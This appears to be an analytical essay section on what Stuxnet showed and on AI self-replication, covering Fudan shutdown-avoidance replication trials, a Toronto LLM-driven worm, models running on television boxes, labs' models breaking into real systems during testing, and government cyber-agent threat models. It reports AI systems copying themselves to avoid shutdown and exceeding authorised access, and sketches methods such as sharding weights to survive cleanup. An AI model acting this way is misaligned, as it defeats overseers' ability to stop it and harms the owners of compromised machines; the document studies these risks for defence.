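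### The dispute over what Stuxnet proved

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, Lindsay (2013) disagreed with the many officials and journalists who called Stuxnet a game changer when it became public. He argued from the facts of the case that turning code into a working weapon was so complicated that attack was harder, and defence more feasible, than people generally thought. He also argued that the technology slightly increased the advantage of strong states over weak ones. In his view, states find such attacks most attractive when deterrence is working, because secret sabotage is an alternative to an open attack that might start a war.

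In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton (2017) compared Stuxnet's costs and benefits for each side and concluded that it probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran. A policy brief based on the article, from Harvard's Belfer Center, calls the attack "relatively ineffective". The brief argues that attackers usually seem to have the advantage because their goals are relatively simple and their victims manage security badly, but that this advantage shrinks when they try to damage physical equipment instead of stealing information.

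Others drew the opposite conclusion. Lucas Kello, who wrote of a "cyber revolution", debated Lindsay in *A Cyber Disagreement*. Langner agrees that Stuxnet needed the resources of a state but denies that similar attacks always would. Stuxnet's makers wanted secrecy and precise control over the damage, and an attacker who wanted neither could skip much of the testing and most of the disguise. Stuxnet also targeted a one-of-a-kind plant, whereas power stations and chemical plants around the world use similar equipment from a few manufacturers.

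Both sides have a good case because they are answering different questions. One is whether such attacks are possible. Stuxnet is strong evidence that malware can cross an air gap, because it was written for controllers with no internet connection and the head of Iran's nuclear agency confirmed that a virus had reached the country's nuclear sites. It is slightly weaker evidence that malware can destroy equipment unnoticed, since the link to the broken centrifuges is circumstantial. Lindsay and Slayton were asking whether such attacks are cheap and effective enough to change the balance between attackers and defenders. One operation cannot settle much about that. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a review of the literature, found no consensus among scholars, though more of them seemed to think attackers have the advantage.

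In Slayton's analysis, the result depends heavily on an organisation's skill at managing complicated technology, so AI could change it. An AI far more skilled than any government's team would lower the part of an attacker's costs that depends on this skill, but the cost of getting test equipment would fall much less.

### Barrat's lessons

Barrat's claim that code can break machines is well supported. Stuxnet contained precise instructions for damaging centrifuges, and the time and place of the breakages at Natanz are consistent with its attack. However, the IR-1 centrifuge was unusually easy to break. Breaking sturdier machines would require a different attack, and some machines have mechanical safety devices that no program can switch off.

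His claim that someone could swap the centrifuges for another target is only partly right. The parts of Stuxnet that spread through Windows would have worked almost anywhere until Microsoft fixed the flaws they exploited. But the sabotage code was useful only against centrifuges arranged as they were at Natanz, so attacking another target would have required learning how it worked and writing new code. Stuxnet's methods are easier to reuse than its code, and Langner lists several that would work on other plants, including feeding a controller false sensor readings and placing malicious code ahead of the controller's normal program.

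Little evidence supports the claim that people traded Stuxnet on the black market. They would hardly have needed to buy it, since copies were on computers in more than 155 countries and Symantec alone had collected 3,280 samples by February 2011. The original source code would have been more valuable, because it is easier to understand and modify. *How the mighty have fallen* (Amir, 2026) reported in September 2026 that a reconstruction of the source code had appeared on the public code-sharing site GitHub. Its creator seems to have made it with the help of AI from published copies of the decompiled program.

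Barrat's warning about power grids was reasonable, and Albright and colleagues had made a similar one in 2010. Langner explains that a grid is a different kind of target because the rest of it can make up for the loss of a single power station, but attacking many stations or substations at once could make the failure spread. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. They took over the operators' computers remotely and opened the circuit breakers, without using Stuxnet's code.

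Attackers have continued to choose easier targets than Natanz. The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign Targeting U.S. and U.K. Water and Energy Systems* (2026) describes attacks on industrial control systems that were exposed to the internet, so the hackers had no air gap to cross. They began with one manufacturer's products and later targeted those of several. None of these attacks has caused anything like the long national power cut that Barrat imagined.

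Barrat also concludes that the makers lost control of Stuxnet. Langner rejects the popular story that a programming error let it escape from Natanz onto the internet, because Stuxnet never attacked random internet addresses as Slammer did. It spread between computers that shared a network or exchanged USB drives, and some of those networks extended across continents through private connections. Its makers collected reports from infected computers, so they probably expected it to travel. They also limited its spread. For example, a copy on a USB drive deleted itself after infecting three computers.

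But the makers could not have called the attack off. They had no means of removing the malicious code from controllers already infected, and in August 2010 Iran's telecommunications company blocked the command servers. From then on, every copy followed its built-in instructions. Barrat is right that the makers lost control, but only in the sense that they could no longer change or withdraw the program.

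### What a superintelligence could work out for itself

A sufficiently intelligent attacker could produce some of what Stuxnet's makers needed just by thinking, but it would have to get the rest from the outside world.

| Requirement | What reasoning could supply | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in Windows | Probably all of them, from a copy of the software | Nothing |
| Sabotage code | Most of it, from manuals and Siemens' software | A controller to test it on |
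| Knowledge of the plant | A good deal, from public information | Exact settings and parts |
| Signing certificates | A plan for stealing them | Access to the companies' computers or offices |
| Proof that the attack works | Predictions from physics | Centrifuges and uranium gas |
| Delivery | A choice of people to target and ways to deceive them | Someone to carry the program inside |

An attacker could learn a surprising amount about Natanz from public information. Langner worked out much of the plant's design, which he had assumed was secret, from Iranian television footage and photographs of a presidential visit. The control screens in the pictures showed how many centrifuges were in each stage and which had failed. But he was working after the attack and could use Stuxnet's code as a guide. Stuxnet's makers did not have that guide when they started, and they knew things that no photograph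 showed.

AI has already helped with one part of the work, understanding code. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne found a sample of Fast16 in 2019 but could not work out what it did until he and a colleague, Vitaly Kamluk, analyzed it with the help of AI. They were defenders, but an attacker would need much the same skill to understand a controller's software.

A superintelligence could probably get by with fewer physical tests by simulating the centrifuges, but it would need measurements to make the simulation accurate. The strength of Iran's rotors could not be calculated from a general theory of metals alone, because it depended on how well Iranian workshops had made them, and flaws varied from rotor to rotor. An attacker willing to accept failures could skip the tests and learn from the attack itself, but would run a greater risk of discovery.

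Stuxnet waited about 27 days between attacks so that the breakages would look like ordinary faults. An AI that wanted the same disguise would also have to wait, and thinking faster would not make the centrifuges respond any faster. If the plant were isolated, the AI would have no direct way to see the results.

An AI would depend less on willing helpers for delivering the malware than for the other requirements. The operation used a mole in 2007, but by 2009 infecting companies whose staff moved between sites was enough. An AI could do the same over the internet, as long as someone eventually carried an infected laptop or drive into the plant. It could not be sure when or whether that would happen.

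An AI seeking only computing power could avoid most of these difficulties, for example by using stolen cloud accounts. The resources Stuxnet required are a better guide to what an AI would need to destroy particular equipment or reach a particular isolated computer.

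## Malware that makes its own decisions

In all the cases that AI-risk writers cited before 2015, people set the aim and method in advance. Morris chose the flaws his worm would exploit, Conficker's operators decided when to update their bots, and Stuxnet's makers wrote the whole attack before the program reached Natanz. The programs could copy themselves without help, but none could look for a new flaw when someone repaired the old one, and none had any use of its own for the machines it captured.

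Since 2024, researchers have tested programs in which a large language model makes some of the decisions. The model proposes a command, ordinary software around it (the "harness") runs the command and returns the result, and the model decides what to try next.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes between AI worms that people release on purpose and AI agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. Both need much the same technical skills, but only the second would match what Omohundro and Bostrom described. If researchers order a model to spread and it succeeds, they learn that it has the skills but not whether it would use them unprompted.

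### What a language model would change

A fixed worm can take over only the machines that have the flaws its author chose. A program that can work out a separate attack for each machine can take over many more. Suppose each of 100 flaws affects 1 percent of machines, independently of the others. A worm that exploits one flaw can take over 1 percent of machines, while a program that can exploit any of them can take over 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63.4 percent. Patching the worm's one flaw on every machine could stop the worm, but it would lower the other program's share only to 63.0 percent.

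The program gives up speed for this reach. Slammer could send thousands of packets a second because it did not analyze its targets. A language model has to examine each target, plan an attack and correct its mistakes. In terms of the spread equation, using a language model increases the number of vulnerable machines but lowers the rate at which each infected machine finds new victims.

A program with its own model and its own goal would not need orders. Defenders beat Conficker's first two versions by blocking the domains where the bots looked for instructions, but this would do little against copies that could decide for themselves what to do next.

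An AI that needed somewhere to run would also choose different machines from the ones criminals use. Criminals can sell access to almost any home connection, but the AI would need memory and processing time, and using them heavily would make it easier to notice.

Other limits would stay the same. To get into a machine, the program would still need a software flaw, a password or a person it could deceive. Its weights would take as long to send as any other file of that size, and each machine would need enough memory for its share of them. Defenders could still disconnect an infected machine and clean it.

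One way around the bandwidth limit is for an agent to copy its text files instead of the model's weights. Agents such as OpenClaw, in which a language model acts on a user's behalf over long periods, get their character and memory from text files totaling about 50 kilobytes, according to the essay *Personality self-replicators*. Copying them over a 100-megabit line would take 0.004 seconds, slightly less than the Nimda worm would take. The new copy would still need a model to run on, and if that model were on a company's servers, the company could cut the copy off.

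### Copying on request

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether a model can set up a working copy of itself, which is the simplest part of the problem. Before each trial, they told the system to "replicate yourself" and then did not intervene. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), they reported that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in nine of ten.

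A critique, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, found statistical gaps in the work. Ten trials give only a rough success rate, since five successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent.

The Fudan team then tested 32 models, and 11 of them created a separate, running copy of themselves, with the same abilities, on a device they had access to (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). This meant logging in, transferring the code and weights, starting the model, and starting the software that let it act. The success rate rose from 10 percent for a model with 14 billion weights, small enough for a personal computer, to 70 percent for one with 123 billion.

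Pan and colleagues chose mainly models with downloadable weights. An agent built on a model that only its maker can run might copy its own software, but every copy would stop working if the maker switched off the server.

As in the earlier study, the researchers asked each system to copy itself. They gave it no procedure, so it had to plan the steps and deal with errors. The figure of 11 out of 32 therefore measures how many systems could copy themselves when asked, not how many tried to escape.

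Pan and colleagues also built three harder scenarios and saw at least one success in each:

- **Survival without an instruction to copy.** While working on an unrelated task, the system learned that people intended to shut it down, and it copied itself so that it could keep pursuing its long-term goal.
- **A difficult destination.** The target device lacked some of the necessary software, had a restricted network connection or was short of disk space.
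- **Avoiding shutdown.** The researchers told the system to avoid termination.

Only the unrelated-task scenario tests initiative. Like most of the older precedents, it is an existence proof, and the researchers designed the situation to bring the behaviour out.

At about the same time, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who created the RepliBench tests, reached the more reassuring conclusion that five leading models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. The two teams set different tasks. RepliBench also covers obtaining money, computers and model weights, and keeping copies running for long periods, whereas Fudan's systems started with their own weights and access to a destination.

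### The University of Toronto worm

In June 2026 a team led from the University of Toronto added the missing step of breaking into machines. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to plan each attack. The team used an ordinary open-weight model from 2025 without retraining it, and ran it on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

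The team released the worm in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which included Linux servers, Windows systems and simulated smart devices. They had planted at least one flaw in each machine. Some flaws were well-known software bugs and others were mistakes such as default passwords. The worm started on one machine with no information about the rest. The team ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without intervening.

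| Stage | Average result per run | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the flaw | 31.3 flaws | 82% of attempts |
| Gain administrator access | 23.1 machines | 44% of attempts |
| Start a new copy | 20.4 machines | 88% of machines it had broken into |

The worm copied itself to 61.8 percent of the network. It broke into 23.1 of the 33 machines, which is 70 percent. Guan and colleagues report 73.8 percent, apparently because they divided 23.1 by the 31.3 flaws instead of the 33 machines.

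Most failed break-ins came from errors in the code the model wrote, not from a bad choice of attack. But other copies could try the same machine again. If each attempt had an independent 44 percent chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 82 percent of the time. In practice, some machines were much harder to break into than others, so repetition helped less than that.

The worm also attacked three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. It read public advisories about the flaws and succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. A fixed worm could not have used a flaw announced after its release. However, these flaws were already known, and the experiment did not test whether the worm could find zero-days.

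The worm took about five days to reach half of the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. The number of infected machines grew roughly linearly at first, whereas Code Red and Slammer spread exponentially. Guan and colleagues point out that the slower spread gives defenders more time to respond, though they expect faster hardware and better models to reduce that time.

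The worm's use of captured GPUs is the closest match to what AI-risk writers had imagined. When the worm captures a machine with a suitable GPU, it installs a copy of the model there. Copies of the worm on weaker machines send their queries to the GPU machines, and if one of those fails, another takes over. An attacker would pay nothing for the extra computing, and no company could stop the worm by closing an account.

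The seven-day runs did not test whether the worm could keep running its model on captured machines. The team had only 30 GPUs for all its experiments, so every copy of the worm used a shared pool that the researchers supplied. In a separate test, the worm set up the model on a captured GPU machine and started a new copy in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8 percent). The paper therefore shows that the worm can spread and can install its model on captured hardware, but not that it can keep itself going for a week on captured hardware alone. The researchers acknowledge that using the shared pool may have made their spreading times too short.

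People also supplied the worm's goal and much of its technical knowledge. Its task was to take over as many machines as possible, and it looked for GPUs because its designers had made them part of how it spread. The harness divided each attack into stages and gave the model relevant technical advice. It also included ready-made tools for copying the worm, because the model often made mistakes when it tried to do this from scratch. The worm did go beyond its instructions in one respect, by changing its own code after some failed attempts.

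The network was an easy target because every machine had a flaw and could reach every other, and none ran defensive software. The team also deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the experiment as stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can hide. It adds that dividing up networks, isolating infected machines, cancelling stolen passwords and fixing flaws would still block the worm's routes.

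In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, cybersecurity experts also objected that they expected an AI agent copying hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network to generate a lot of suspicious traffic. This objection applies less to the Toronto worm, whose model takes up at most 80 gigabytes. A company's internal 10-gigabit network could carry that in about a minute, although a 100-megabit line would need nearly two hours.

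### Models on television boxes

The Toronto worm needs at least some machines with data-centre GPUs, which few homes have. Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, considered the household devices common in today's botnets. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they concluded in October that small models might be only months away from copying themselves across such devices.

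*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes running a model with 26 billion weights across 15 unbranded Android television boxes, bought for about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, an agent would need about three days to write 100,000 tokens, which is consistent with Zhou and Freeman's estimate that the number of copies would take days to double.

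The boxes were on one local network, but few homes have 15 of them. The boxes are so slow that spreading them across different homes would add relatively little delay. If each of 15 transfers added 50 milliseconds, the time per token would rise from about 2.6 to 3.3 seconds.

Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese account of the work, reports the researchers' estimate that a botnet of 2 million such devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model. The researchers believe Kimwolf reached that size at its peak. Together, the copies would produce as much output as about 40 H100s, compared with a theoretical maximum of 100 H100s for 2 million home devices. Renting 40 H100s at $2 an hour each would cost about $700,000 a year. Starting from one copy and doubling every three days, the AI would fill the botnet in about seven weeks.

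These 133,000 copies would be hard to eliminate, since they would have no central server, but each would think extremely slowly.

In a separate test, Zhou and Freeman examined the ability to spread. They had GLM-5.2, a more capable open model, try to install a model with 8 billion weights on eight simulated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. The researchers had removed some of the devices' security, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), and they regard the results as an upper limit. GLM-5.2 also planned the attacks, so the trials did not show that a model as small as the one it installed could continue the spread by itself.

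Zhou and Freeman report that models with 30 billion weights or fewer can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. A model with 9 billion weights got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Wallstreetcn reports that the success rate for this step rose from 45 percent to as much as 84 percent when each generation of copies passed notes about earlier problems to the next. Earlier worms could not learn from their failures in this way.

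Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2's results by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Saxton quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Saxton tried a much smaller model, with 1 billion weights, on a household computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. He gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to control, and it reported switching on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

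Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a far stronger prediction. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* quotes his warning that a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. This resembles the old forum claim that a superhuman machine would be "everywhere moments later", but with a timescale of months. The evidence from the television boxes does not support such a strong claim. A swarm with better hardware could do much more, but it would still need a way into every common kind of system.

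### Models that broke into real systems

In these experiments, researchers expected the models to attack and took steps to contain them. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which their models had entered real organisations' systems during testing.

One of OpenAI's models broke into two outside companies without a person directing it, and days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations (Common Dreams). OpenAI's model reached the internet through a zero-day vulnerability, while Anthropic's models had a connection because someone had misconfigured the test environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

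Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. This was untrue because of a misunderstanding with the partner running the evaluation, and the models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Both companies tested without the extra safeguards they apply to public models, to measure what the models could do.

OpenAI's case is stronger evidence about confinement because the model got past a barrier meant to contain it. It makes Bostrom's scenario of an AI hacking its way out of an isolated computer much less hypothetical. But gaining internet access is a smaller step than moving the model's weights to another computer and running them there.

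Anthropic's case shows that a model can break into a stranger's computer without trying to escape. The model was carrying out an assigned task and was mistaken about where it was, but the result for the organisations it entered was the same as if it had been trying to escape. Press accounts of both disclosures describe break-ins but no attempts to collect hardware.

### Who set the aim

Cases in which people use AI to attack others are much more common. Guan and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and people stepped in at only four to six important decisions. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and concludes that AI lets attackers work faster and pursue more targets with fewer resources. In these cases, people still choose the purpose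 of the attack, even when the model chooses most of the steps.

| Case | Who set the aim | Whether the system sought computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Fudan's main tests | Researchers told it to copy itself | No, it already had access to the device |
| Fudan's shutdown scenario | Researchers set an unrelated task, and the system decided to copy itself | It sought a place to keep running |
| ROME, Alibaba's training agent | Developers set other tasks | Yes, it used GPUs it already had to mine cryptocurrency |
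| Toronto worm | Researchers told it to spread | Yes, by design |
| Anthropic's device tests | Researchers told it to spread | Yes, by design |
| OpenAI's July 2026 incident | Happened during an evaluation | Not reported |
| Anthropic's July 2026 incident | Models followed an assigned exercise | Not reported |
| Attackers using AI | People | Only if it served the attackers' purpose |

In none of these cases did an AI decide by itself to break into other people's computers so that it could run on them.

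The gap may matter less than it seems. If Omohundro was right that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources, an AI with a broad task might capture hardware as a step toward completing it. A handful of incidents is too few to show how often models would do this.

### An agent built by a government

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) predict that governments will build AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks without human help. They argue that one of these agents could escape control even without superintelligence or unusual desires.

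Security specialists often divide a cyberattack into seven stages, from studying the target to carrying out the mission. Dubber and Lazar find that existing AI tools could already do nearly all of the first six with little help, and that the main remaining problem was combining the tools and making reliable decisions at the end. The Toronto worm has since combined several stages in one program.

They then argue that governments have reasons to build such agents before they are safe. Threatening an enemy's electricity, fuel or water puts pressure on it. A small country without nuclear weapons might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed its leadership. Competition would push states to deploy these systems without enough testing.

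The last part of the argument is that an agent could survive by copying itself. A robot weapon that escapes control eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition, but software does not. The agent could spread copies across many countries, or divide its weights into pieces and store each piece on several machines. If defenders cleaned only some machines, the rest could make new copies, so they would have to find every piece.

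Storing more copies of an agent's weights can greatly raise the chance that a complete set survives a cleanup. Suppose an agent divides its weights into 15 pieces, as in the television-box test, and defenders clean 90 percent of its machines at random. If ten machines hold each piece, the chance that at least one copy of every piece survives is about 0.2 percent. If 100 machines hold each piece, the chance is more than 99.9 percent. That takes 1,500 machines, far fewer than a large botnet has.

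Real defenders would not clean machines at random, though. Patching a shared flaw could remove most of the machines at once, as could blocking a server they all used to find each other. Surviving pieces would also be useless until the agent had enough machines to run them again.

Dubber and Lazar concede that delay, coordination and limited bandwidth "impose real limits on responsiveness and stealth", but they regard these as engineering problems that would probably take a few years to overcome. Zhou and Freeman's test partly supports this view. A model ran on cheap devices, but too slowly to be good at commanding a military operation.

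They also answer three objections:

- **AI agents are too fragile.** Dubber and Lazar reply that computers communicate in standard formats, which makes networks easier for software to understand than a battlefield. The 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya caused more than $14 billion in damage without being able to adapt at all.
- **They are too large to hide.** Thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without prompt detection. An agent could put its full model only on powerful machines that nobody watches, and a small program everywhere else.
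- **Governments could ban them.** Such weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and a country cannot prove what it has without revealing the flaws it relies on. Stolen code also spreads more easily than nuclear material.

The reply about fragility is the weakest. WannaCry and NotPetya show that simple code can do great damage quickly, but people fear a complicated system that keeps working for years after its makers lose control. The reply about size is better, but a thief needs to move the data only once, while a model uses processing time for as long as it runs. Dubber and Lazar suggest that an agent could avoid notice by running only occasionally, but it would then get less done.

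### Defenders with AI

Defenders can use the same technology. Guan and colleagues suggest that organisations use AI to find flaws in their own systems before an attacker does, and that researchers could adapt the Toronto worm to find and repair such flaws. Dubber and Lazar propose AI that monitors for unusual behaviour, decoy machines that attract pieces of an agent for defenders to study, and false data that disrupts its decisions. They also propose dividing up the networks of power and water companies and keeping manual controls.

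Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, suggests that people may need to release AI agents onto the internet to act like white blood cells against hostile ones. Such agents would have to enter strangers' computers to clean them, and a mistake in the agents could spread, as one did in the Xerox worms.

Defenders have some advantages over an attacker with an equally good model. A company can examine its own source code and settings, while an outsider has to infer them. The company can also give its AI as much computing power as it can afford, without hiding the electricity use. But the attacker needs only one route in, and the company may take weeks to test and install a patch that its AI wrote in minutes.

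This helps some owners much more than others. A cloud company can have AI check its machines every day, but nobody does this for an old television box whose maker no longer issues updates. An AI whose only goal was to keep running might do well on neglected home devices, but one whose goal was to gain a lot of computing power would have to take it from companies that can afford strong defences.

This kind of defence can work against most real attacks. Guan and colleagues point out that these depend less on zero-days than on known flaws, unpatched systems and configuration mistakes. Anthropic regards AI that develops attack code on a large scale as a danger, but sees more risk in the speed and reach that AI gives attackers throughout an attack. If that is right, AI has so far done more to make attacks faster and cheaper than to create new kinds of attack.

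The Toronto worm fits this description only in part. It exploited no new kinds of flaw, but a single program could find a different flaw on each machine, and its designers built it to use the GPUs it captured to plan further attacks.
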